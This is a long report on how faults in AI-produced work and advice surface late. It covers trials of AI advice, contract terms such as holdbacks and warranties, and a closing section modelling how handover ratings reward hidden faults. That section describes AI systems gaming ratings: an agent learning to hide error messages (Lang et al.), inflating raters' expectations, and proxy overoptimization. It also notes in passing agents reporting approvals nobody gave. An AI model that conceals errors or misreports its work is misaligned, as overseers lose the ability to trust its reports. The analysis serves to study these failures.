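The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The top of the interval is an 18% increase, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that criterion.

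The result doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that it "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The difference in aggressive cancers (43 with AI, 59 without) is more striking, but one that large would appear by chance about one time in nine.

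The later figures also affect how to interpret the early ones. The percentages in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The researchers had divided the women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Most of the extra 76 therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, but each still counts as a success in the sensitivity figure. Data from later screening rounds, and eventually on deaths, would help to show how many of each there were.

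AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, points out that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. The women had their scans in 2021 and 2022, so a hospital that buys screening software today will probably get a newer version whose results nobody has tracked for two years.

Even so, MASAI provides much better evidence than exists for most AI advice. It assigns people at random, compares AI-supported work with good human work, and measures a later outcome.

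No trial yet seems to have followed patients for years after a language model advised their clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In the first version, from February 2024, a clinician could click a button during a visit to get a language model's comments on their notes or treatment. Penda reviewed the notes from before the comments, the comments and the final notes, and found some improvements in care. Better notes and treatment plans are surrogates for patients' health, because a patient benefits only if the new plan is right and they follow it.

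### Personal advice after three weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the largest trial of what happens after people take a chatbot's advice. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

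Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were not much more careful when the advice was important. More than 60% had followed even the advice that another model rated as having the highest stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

Following the advice didn't make people any happier than the control group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later the two groups showed no measurable difference. In every group, about 6–8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

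Among people with a problem, those who followed the advice felt better afterwards than those who did not, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, which served as the control. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to report good news. A company that surveyed only users with a problem could have presented the difference as proof that its advice works.

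Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better with a doctor, a friend or no conversation. For many kinds of advice, well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of success. Someone who leaves a bad job may feel worse for months before feeling better, and someone who ignores a symptom may feel fine for years.

Luettgau and colleagues also used a filter to replace potentially harmful messages. They estimate that 22 participants, or about 1%, would otherwise have received at least one. The low rate is reassuring about ordinary questions, but the participants were not a clinical sample, and a public chatbot may not have the same filter.

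*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial with an even less clear outcome. Participants spent four days on career exercises, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or in an online journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The agent may have helped them see that a plan was bad, or it may have talked them out of a good one. The trial followed up after one month, which is too early to know how their careers turned out.

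People form opinions of an AI adviser long before they see the results of its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model every day for five days. How competent, useful and close to them the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had personal information about them. Few of their relationships can have changed much in five days, so these opinions are weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

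Early improvements may also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found in a month-long trial that people felt better after talking to an AI that tried to build a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided doing so. The benefit shrank with repeated conversations, and participants' psychological and social health did not improve.

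No known study has followed users of general chatbots for years and recorded what happened to their money or their health. A convincing one would offer a chatbot to a random half of its volunteers and get permission to check everyone's pension or medical records for the next decade. It would have to compare everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it, regardless of who used it, because people who choose to use it may differ in other ways. It might also need a very large sample, because about 106,000 women were too few to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The chatbot would be ten years out of date by the end, but the study could at least show which early measurements had predicted the later results.

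### A poisoning after three months

Trials are also unlikely to detect rare disasters. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had wanted to cut table salt (sodium chloride) from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced it for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychiatric symptoms. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and that he spent three weeks in hospital.

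The man's doctors never saw his conversations with ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, or mentioned it as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning, and he misunderstood. They learned about the chatbot only because he told them after his psychosis was under control. A patient who had not recovered, or who was embarrassed, might never have mentioned it.

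This single case, like the public cases of invented references, can't show how often such harm occurs. But the lack of serious harm in a trial isn't strong evidence that such harm is rare. If chatbot health advice seriously injured one user in every 10,000, a trial with 2,302 people would have only about a 21% chance of including at least one case. At that rate, the advice would seriously injure 1,000 people among 10 million users.

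A case report can still reveal a kind of fault that nobody had thought to test for. This one also shows how the patient could have caught the fault earlier. Before acting on a chatbot's medical advice, a patient can ask what should happen next, by what date, and which symptoms would mean the advice was wrong. For a change of diet or medicine, they can also check the exact substance and dose with a pharmacist. If they later see a doctor about anything unexpected, they should mention the advice and bring a copy of the conversation. The man's doctors could then have tested for bromide sooner and would have known what ChatGPT had told him.

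## Setting acceptance terms that cover later faults

A principal and a supplier can agree before the work starts on what will happen if a fault turns up after sign-off, which is much harder once both know what the fault will cost. Suppose a hotel company agrees to pay a contractor $100,000 for a new booking program, most of which a coding agent will write. The company can ask for a record of how the contractor made the program, accept it provisionally, hold back part of the payment, plan a second inspection and settle who pays for late faults.

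### Recording how the work was made

The record should show which AI system and version produced each part, what instructions it received, which sources and outside software it used, and who checked the result. If the work is a report, the record should also include copies of the sources, because web pages change.

Once a fault is found, a record of how each piece of work was produced helps the principal find related ones. If a report turns out to contain an invented reference, the client can look up other reports from the same system and instructions and check those next.

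Keeping a record takes little work if the tools save everything automatically, although somebody has to protect any confidential material in the instructions. The record is less reliable if people reconstruct it from memory or if the agent writes its own account, since agents sometimes report approvals that nobody gave. The model's name may not be enough to identify the version used. In a June 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI reserves the right to update its services and promises notice when an update materially reduces what they can do. Smaller changes may come without notice, so the record also needs the original output, because the same instructions could give a different answer six months later.

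### Getting suppliers to disclose their use of AI

A client may not know that it needs such a record unless the supplier discloses its use of AI. Two recent sets of government rules do little to make consultants disclose it.

A new AI clause from the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause applies when the government buys AI but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally, so it may not cover a consultant who writes a report with a chatbot. The clause gives the contractor seven days to tell the government about any material change that makes the system's performance or truthfulness worse, a requirement worth copying into private contracts.

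IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes the guidance Australia's Department of Finance gives its own staff. Staff must disclose AI content that significantly influences a decision, that a reader could mistake for human work, or that no subject expert has checked. They don't have to disclose routine drafting that a staff member has reviewed and approved. A client could put the same three conditions in a consultant's contract, but the exemption is risky because a consultant who skimmed and approved a list of invented references would not have to disclose that AI wrote it.

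Nearly every supplier will soon answer "yes" if asked only whether they used AI, so it is more useful for a clause to require them to disclose which parts AI produced and how someone checked them. The client can then inspect the weakest parts. Suppliers can still lie, and the client will often be unable to tell.

### Accepting the work provisionally

The hotel company could run the new program at one of its 50 hotels for a month before using it everywhere. If the hotels take 10,000 bookings a day between them, one hotel takes about 200, so the trial reaches 3,000 bookings in 15 days. That gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one booking in 1,000. During the trial, a fault can affect only that hotel's bookings, which are about 2% of the company's total.

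A month's trial requires the company to run two systems and the contractor to wait for a final decision. It will also miss a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year, or only when a guest pays in a currency the trial hotel never handles. Trials also often fail because the program spreads to other hotels and nobody decides whether to accept it. The contract should state the date of the decision, who makes it, and what happens if that person doesn't decide by then.

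Mondaq's *How To Use Contracts To Manage AI Development Risk*, a guide for Australian businesses, suggests testing a system's reliability before deployment and keeping the right to contest its outputs while confidence in it is still developing. It recommends these terms mainly for complex, custom-built systems, since they may be too much trouble for a short job.

Limited use works less well for advice. A client who moves a tenth of their savings into a new pension plan limits the possible loss, but a month later they will know hardly any more about whether the plan is good.

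### Keeping some of the money

A *holdback* is a part of the price that the client pays only after a set period. Suppose the hotel company holds back $10,000 for 180 days. If faults appear that cost $7,000 to repair, the contractor has a good reason to return and repair them. If the repairs would cost $25,000, a contractor who cares only about this contract will give up the $10,000 and leave. The company can still put that money toward hiring somebody else, even if the contractor has gone bankrupt.

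If the client holds back $10,000 for 180 days, the delay costs the contractor about $400 at 8% interest, which the contractor will probably add to the price. The main danger is that the client will invent faults to avoid paying. The contract can reduce this risk by defining a fault in advance and naming an independent expert to settle disagreements.

A right to correction (usually called a *warranty*) requires the supplier to repair faults free of charge for a set period. It doesn't delay payment, but it is little use if the supplier has closed or refuses to do the work. The Australian government recovered part of Deloitte's fee because Deloitte agreed to repay it. A client that still holds the final instalment doesn't need the supplier's agreement. The warranty period should restart for any repaired part, since a repair can introduce new faults.

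A team that uses a coding agent directly has nobody to hold money back from. It can set aside some of its own budget for repairs instead, so that the project doesn't look cheaper than it is.

### How long the period should be

The right length depends on how quickly faults show. Suppose half of all the faults that will ever appear do so within a time *h*, half of the remainder in the next *h*, and so on. The share that a warranty of length *t* catches is then:

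1 − 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is the time it takes for half of the remaining faults to appear. If *h* is 60 days, a 90-day warranty covers 65% of the faults and a 180-day warranty covers 87.5%. If *h* is ten years, a 90-day warranty covers 1.7%. These values of *h* are illustrations, not measurements.

| Half of faults show within | 90 days catches | 180 days catches | One year catches | Time needed to catch 90% |
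|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (perhaps code) | 65% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 199 days |
| One year (perhaps a report) | 16% | 29% | 50% | 3.3 years |
| Ten years (perhaps pension advice) | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 33 years |

A standard 180-day warranty would therefore cover the booking program quite well but give almost no protection for a pension plan. A 33-year warranty would suit the pension plan, but hardly any adviser would offer one. It would also be far too long for the booking program, which the company will probably have replaced several times by then.

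The formula assumes that a fault hidden for a year is as likely to appear tomorrow as one hidden for a day, which may not be true of real faults. A program may have some faults that appear almost immediately and others in code that rarely runs. Suppose half of the faults have an *h* of 15 days and the other half an *h* of 644 days. Half of all faults still appear within 60 days, but a 180-day warranty catches only 59% of them. A team can use its own repair records to check whether its warranty is long enough. If repairs are still arriving at a steady rate when the warranty ends, it is too short.

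### Inspecting the work a second time

A second inspection looks for faults that nobody has reported, and it is most useful when faults are slow to appear. Suppose an inspection at 180 days finds 40% of the faults still hidden. In the booking program, 12.5% of all faults are still hidden by then, so the inspection finds another 5% of the total. In the pension advice, nearly 97% are still hidden, so it finds about 39% of the total.

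The inspector should make checks that the first inspection did not, because repeating the earlier ones will mostly miss the same faults. For the program, that could mean a trial extension or a review of the bookings that staff had to correct by hand. For a report, it could mean redoing the calculation behind the main recommendation, and for a pension plan, comparing the current fees and the mix of shares and bonds with the original plan.

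The main cost is the inspector's time, perhaps two days for a program of this size. The inspection should take place about a month before the warranty ends, so that the client has time to report any faults. The inspection is easy to skip when nothing seems wrong and everybody has moved on to other work, so the client should book the inspector and set aside the money at sign-off.

### Who pays if the contract is silent

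If the contract doesn't say who pays for a late fault, the principal often does, and probably can't recover the cost from the AI provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to accept, and to tell their users, that nobody should rely on factual statements in its models' outputs without checking them independently. OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, don't guarantee that content will be accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer test versions of its products "as-is", with no promise to cover customers' legal claims.

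Such terms also appear outside AI. ConductAtlas has found similar disclaimers on 292 platforms. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a contractor that gives the hotel company a warranty should expect to pay for the repairs itself.

### When product liability law applies

Product liability law can override a provider's terms when a faulty product injures somebody. The most important new law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products*, which applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (Some summaries have "after 9 December", the wording before an official correction in May.) Software, AI systems and cloud services all count as products. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

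The Directive leaves out most of the late faults in this report:

- Only people can claim, not companies.
- They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial loss.
- They can claim for damaged property unless they use it only for work, and for lost data only if they don't use it for work at all.
- Information is not a product, so a report with invented references falls outside the rules.

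The hotel company therefore couldn't claim for lost bookings, and a saver couldn't claim for a poor pension. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves any losses from its AI agent with the client. The Directive would not change who bears those losses when they are financial. It is less clear how a court would treat a health chatbot whose wrong answer led to an injury, because the chatbot is software but the answer might count as information.

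A principal can also be liable to injured users. A company that sells an AI-built health app under its own name counts as the manufacturer, whoever wrote the code. It can't contract out of this liability, but it can agree with its contractor which of them will ultimately bear the cost. It also can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

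Anyone with another kind of loss has to rely on a contract or national law. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring such rules back. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether software and AI should count as products, according to *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (Legal 500, 2026).

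### Time limits on claims

Under the Directive, injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if they couldn't sue in time because the injury was slow to appear. An update starts a new ten-year period only if it substantially changes the product.

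In England and Wales, the *Limitation Act 1980* gives a client six years to sue a negligent adviser, or three years from when the client knew enough to sue, if that is later. Walker, the judge in *Trainer v Cramer Pelmont (a firm)*, explained that the six years start when the client suffers real damage. The three years start once the client knows, or could reasonably have found out, the essence of the claim. HSF Kramer (2006), a law firm, describes a case in which the House of Lords applied this test of knowledge and refused to give a client more than six years to sue its accountants.

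The *Limitation Act 1980* also bars any such claim 15 years after the negligent act, even if nobody could have known about the damage. In an example from Wright Hassall's *When is it too late to sue for negligence*, a pension adviser makes unsuitable investments in 2006 and the client finds out in 2022, a year too late to sue.

The warranty formula gives a rough estimate of how many faults these final limits exclude. The last column is based on the assumptions that half of all faults appear within ten years and that the client started using the advice or product when the period began.

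| Final limit | Applies to | Share of faults that show in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | EU product claims | 50% |
| 15 years | Negligence in England and Wales, except personal injury | 65% |
| 25 years | EU product claims for injuries that are slow to appear | 82% |

On these assumptions, about a third of faults appear too late for the client to claim anything, both under the 15-year limit for pension advice and under a 90-day warranty for code.

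### The case against long periods

Clients pay for a longer warranty through a higher price. Suppose the booking program has eight latent faults, half of the remaining faults appear in each 60-day period, and each costs $1,000 to repair. A 180-day warranty covers seven of them. Extending it to a year covers about one more, which adds about $1,000 in repairs.

Meanwhile, the hotel company keeps changing the program. Suppose its changes cause two new problems every 60 days. In the first 60 days, the contractor hears about four latent faults and two problems the company caused. In the last six months of a one-year warranty, it hears about one latent fault and six problems the company caused. If finding the cause of each problem costs $300, the contractor spends $1,800 diagnosing the company's problems to make one $1,000 repair. It will either charge for this in advance or end up arguing with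 the company about who caused each problem.

Long warranty periods also prevent the supplier from closing its accounts, which is hardest on small firms. The supplier may also go out of business before the warranty ends. If one supplier in ten does so each year, only 35% will still exist after ten years. A client who believes a warranty will cover everything may inspect the work less carefully before accepting it.

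A longer warranty period gives suppliers more reason to prevent late faults, because they have to pay for them, and suppliers usually know better than the client where the weak points are. This argument is good for the first few months of a program's life, when most problems are the supplier's fault, but it gets weaker as the client changes more of the code. For the booking program, 180 days seems a sensible compromise. A limit on the total cost of repairs can also make a longer warranty affordable. The US government's AI clause limits a different cost. FedScoop reports that if the government ends a contract because the contractor failed, the contractor pays decommissioning costs of at most 25% of the order's value.

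### Settling a dispute with the records

With good records, the contractor and the hotel company can often work out in an afternoon who caused a problem. They need a copy of the program exactly as the company accepted it, with the same versions of any outside software. Each side should keep a copy and its *hash*, a short code calculated from the files that will come out different if anyone has altered them.

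When a fault appears after acceptance, the two sides can repeat the failing action on the accepted copy. If it fails there too, the fault was already present at sign-off and the contractor should repair it. If it works, something has changed since. Even after 1,000 changes, they can find the responsible one in about ten tests by testing the version halfway through, then repeatedly halving the range that contains the fault. If the old copy works only with an old version of an outside service, neither side made a mistake, and the contract should say who pays to keep up with such changes.

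The contract can use this test. For example, the contractor could promise to repair for free any failure that the company reports within 180 days and that also occurs in the accepted copy.

Advice cannot be rerun, so the record should instead show what the client told the adviser and what the adviser recommended. If a pension plan turns out badly because the client had a large debt, the record will show whether the adviser knew about the debt.

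Records can also affect the outcome of a court case. Under the Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, or if the product lacks logs that the law requires. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany's version of the law also allows courts to demand evidence from third parties, such as software providers.

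Testing the old copy doesn't settle every dispute. In the Go example, the missing heartbeats did no harm until a later change needed them. The client could call that a latent fault, and the supplier could reply that nobody had asked for the heartbeats to be available. The instructions in the record may show who is right. If the client also wrote down at the start which later changes the work had to support, they will have much less to argue about.

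## Why ratings given at handover reward hidden faults

A contract can make a supplier pay for late faults, but AI training usually has no equivalent penalty. Raters score the work at handover, training adjusts the system to score higher, and nobody lowers the score when a fault appears six months later. A simple model shows how much this could reduce lasting quality.

### Dividing one unit of effort

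Suppose a system has one unit of effort for each piece of work. It spends a share e₁ on visible quality, such as a clear layout and passing tests, and the rest, e₂, on lasting quality, such as sensible handling of unusual inputs. Each kind of quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so four times the effort gives twice the quality.

Lasting quality is worth twice as much to the principal as visible quality, but the rater notices only a tenth of that worth:

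- True value = √e₁ + 2√e₂
- Handover rating = √e₁ + 0.2√e₂

At the best split, a little more effort adds the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving some of it would raise the total. If w is the weight on lasting quality, this means that 1/(2√e₁) = w/(2√e₂), so e₂ = w²e₁. The two shares add up to 1, which gives:

e₂ = w² / (1 + w²)

With the true weight of 2, lasting quality should get 80% of the effort. With the rater's weight of 0.2, it gets about 4%.

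| Split | Effort on lasting quality | Handover rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest true value | 80% | 0.63 | 2.24 |
| Even | 50% | 0.85 | 2.12 |
| Highest rating | 4% | 1.02 | 1.37 |

Moving from the split with the highest true value to the one with the highest rating raises the rating by 63% and lowers the true value by 39%. A developer who sees only the ratings would think the system had improved a lot.

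This can happen without any intent to deceive. Training makes whatever scored well more common, so it can reach the 4% split even if the system has no concept of a rater or a fault. Collecting more ratings at handover wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same rating.

A better check at handover helps. If the system maximises a rating with weight w, the true value of its work is (1 + 2w)/√(1 + w²).

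| Rater's weight on lasting quality | Effort on lasting quality | True value | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.37 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.79 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.12 | 95% |
| 2 (correct) | 80% | 2.24 | 100% |
| 4 | 94% | 2.18 | 98% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rater who notices only half of what lasting quality is worth still gets 95% of the possible value. Early improvements matter most, since going from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.42 while going from 1 to 2 adds only 0.11. A trainer may therefore not have to find every hidden fault. Trying a few odd inputs before rating each program might recover much of the loss.

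### Workers who are paid for part of the job

Economists studied this problem in people long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for one task makes the worker put more effort into it and less into the rest. A factory that pays by the piece may get more goods, but of lower quality. If it also enforces quality, the workers may neglect the machines instead.

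"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) found that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes for the same time. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores had argued for a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drop creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered.

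For an AI system, the equivalent of a fixed wage is to train less on the rating, or not at all. This works only if the system already does a reasonable job, because it protects good habits the system learned beforehand. In the effort model, a system that ignored the rating and split its effort evenly would produce a true value of 2.12, compared with 1.37 for one that maximised the rating.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker who owns the machine may use it too cautiously or spend too much time looking after it. In the table, this corresponds to a weight of 4, where the system puts so much effort into lasting quality that the visible part suffers. With these numbers, the resulting loss is small.

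### Scores that leave something out

The true value in the effort model never falls below 1, because even a system that ignores lasting quality still does the visible part of the job. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the damage can be worse. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, these attributes compete for limited resources, and the system maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in score that includes only some of those attributes.

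One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The total rises at first because the system can put its initial resources to better use, then falls as it takes resources from diversity and well-being.

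Under stronger conditions, the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level if two things hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. One case where this holds is when each attribute becomes less and less worth its cost as there is more of it.
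- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. If it can only fall to a harmless minimum, the damage stops there.

The second condition separates useless work from harmful work. A report with no useful analysis is worthless, but medical advice that leaves out a drug interaction can harm a patient far more than good advice would have helped.

The theorem applies only to proxies that omit an attribute completely, so it doesn't cover a rater who gives lasting quality a weight of 0.2. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth made a similar criticism this year. They extend the theory to proxies that respond to every attribute and find that disastrous proxies still exist under certain conditions.

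A small example involves a railway junction with four possible settings. The system's values match people's on three of them, but it gives its highest value to the setting that makes two trains collide. This system could pass a test that allowed disagreement on a quarter of the settings, though the example is little evidence of how often that would happen.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of systems exploiting a flawed objective are benign, and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They argue that catastrophe becomes likely only when a very capable system pursues a fixed objective in a complex environment.

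Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), notes that existing theory typically doesn't distinguish catastrophic results from merely disappointing ones. It suggests comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. In the effort model, having no work done is worth 0, so a true value of 1.37 is disappointing but not catastrophic.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

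*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only some of what the system did, such as the log of a software installation. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the work according to that belief. Standard RLHF treats the score as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to produce work that looks good to someone who sees only that part.

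The rater can overestimate or underestimate the work. Lang and colleagues use the average size of each error to define two failures, both relative to a system that really does the best work:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the work by more, and the work looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the work by less, but the work itself is worse.

They proved that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater.

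Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that can hide error messages while it installs software. If an installation fails, a visible error scores −2, while a hidden failure scores −5 because the user finds out later, at a worse moment. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, which scores 0. The rater therefore gives an empty log −1, which is higher than the −2 for an honest error message, so training favours hiding the error. If the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 40% likely, an empty log would score lower than an error message.

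Suspicion can cause overjustification instead. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally prints nothing, and a suspicious user takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the step. The agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A coding agent might similarly write ten pages about its testing when it would have been better to run more tests.

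The researchers checked both examples in small simulations with an artificial rater. The agent switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted, and the results for long logs matched the theory in all but four cases. The simulations confirm the calculation, but they don't measure how suspicious real raters are.

### Neglect, concealment and raised expectations

A system can earn a higher rating than its work deserves in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

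The effort model describes neglect, in which the system puts little effort into what the rater can't see. Neglect can mislead the rater even though the system hides nothing. Suppose a rater is used to work from the truly best split of effort and assumes the unseen part is as good as before. After training has moved the effort to visible quality, this rater will estimate the work's value at 2.63 when it is really 1.37. This meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation. A more thorough check reduces neglect because it gives the unseen part more weight.

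Concealment means that the system removes evidence of a fault that the rater would otherwise have noticed, as the agent did with the error messages. People do this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Studying the finished work more closely may not help if the evidence is gone, so the rater needs a record that the system can't edit.

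The system can also raise the rater's expectations by describing the work or its likely results too favourably. This matters most for advice, because a rating given at handover is largely a guess about how the advice will turn out. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and tells them the money is growing when it isn't. Their theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that what the rater sees depends on what happened and not directly on what the system says about it. Raters can protect themselves by judging the work without the system's account of it, or by waiting to see the results.

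Adding such reassurance to the effort model makes the outcome worse. Suppose the system can also spend a share of its effort, e₃, on reassuring the rater, which adds √e₃ to the rating and nothing to the true value. The split with the highest rating is then 49% on visible quality, 49% on reassurance and 2% on lasting quality. The true value falls from 1.37 to 0.98, because reassurance takes effort from both visible and lasting quality.

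Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the same pressures across a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, and machine learning can try a huge number of strategies. Persuading somebody is much easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. Christiano expects the gap between how well we achieve these two kinds of goal to widen. In one of his examples, law enforcement makes people feel safer by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, which combines concealment with raised expectations.

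Trial and error can correct a fault only if the fault appears before the work is rated. A rating given after ten minutes can reflect a dialog box that doesn't open, but not a pension plan that drifts into too many shares over 15 years.

Christiano thinks people will manage for a while by noticing problems and improving the measures, until the systems become too complex for that. The effort model supports only the first part of this forecast. A principal who keeps finding late faults can change the rating, and the table of weights suggests that even a modest change would help a lot.

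### Choosing the best-rated of many outputs

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose an agent divides its effort at random each time, with every split equally likely. A team asks for several versions of the same work and keeps the one with the highest handover rating.

| Versions to choose from | Average rating of the one kept | Average true value of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
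| 1 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.38 |

With 100 versions, the result is almost the same as if training had maximised the rating. The same thing can happen to someone who asks several chatbots a question and keeps the answer they like most.

These versions differ only in how they divide the effort, so a version can gain visible quality only by losing lasting quality. Real versions also differ in overall competence. If visible and lasting quality varied independently and by the same amount, choosing by the rating would still improve the true value, but only 61% as much as choosing by the true value would.

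In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the imitations, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the best-scoring one. The relationship between the imitation's score and the gold score was similar for both methods, and with enough optimisation the gold score stopped rising and began to fall. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't automatically avoid the problem. But the gold score was also a model's immediate judgement, so the experiment shows what happens when a rating is an imperfect copy and doesn't cover consequences that appear later.

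### When the argument is weak

The argument depends on a trade-off between visible and lasting quality, which is often small. An agent that carefully works out what a function should do will probably write code that passes the tests and copes with later changes. Suppose half of the effort spent on visible quality also counts towards lasting quality. The best-rated split then puts all the effort into visible quality and has a true value of 2.41, 1% below the best possible 2.45. In the original model, the loss was 39%.

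The studies of code suggest that the truth is between these cases. Pan and colleagues found that the disadvantage of building on agents' code disappeared when that code passed hidden tests, as one would expect if visible and lasting quality mostly rise together. But in the SlopCodeBench experiment, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid bad habits made its code tidier and lowered the share of stages it solved. A trainer can look for a trade-off by checking whether, among past work with similar ratings, the most polished pieces needed more repairs later.

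The argument is also weaker when raters are experts, because they give more weight to lasting quality. An experienced developer may spot a swallowed error that a beginner would miss. Expertise helps less if the rater has only two minutes, or if the fault depends on something nobody can know yet.

Raters can partly make up for not seeing the work by knowing how the system usually behaves. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, would give the correct rating on average even without seeing anything. They call this unrealistic, and training makes it harder because the system's behaviour keeps changing. Still, a developer could tell raters how often similar work from the current version has failed, or change the training method to allow for what raters couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tested a changed training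 method in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to rule out hiding errors.

A small amount of optimisation may do more good than harm. Suppose an untrained system wastes 80% of its effort and divides the rest evenly, which gives a rating of 0.38 and a true value of 0.95. If training first removes the waste, the rating rises to 0.85 and the true value to 2.12. If further training then shifts effort towards visible quality, the rating rises to 1.02 but the true value falls to 1.37. The system is still better than it was before training, but it has lost nearly two-thirds of its gain in true value, even though its rating rose throughout.

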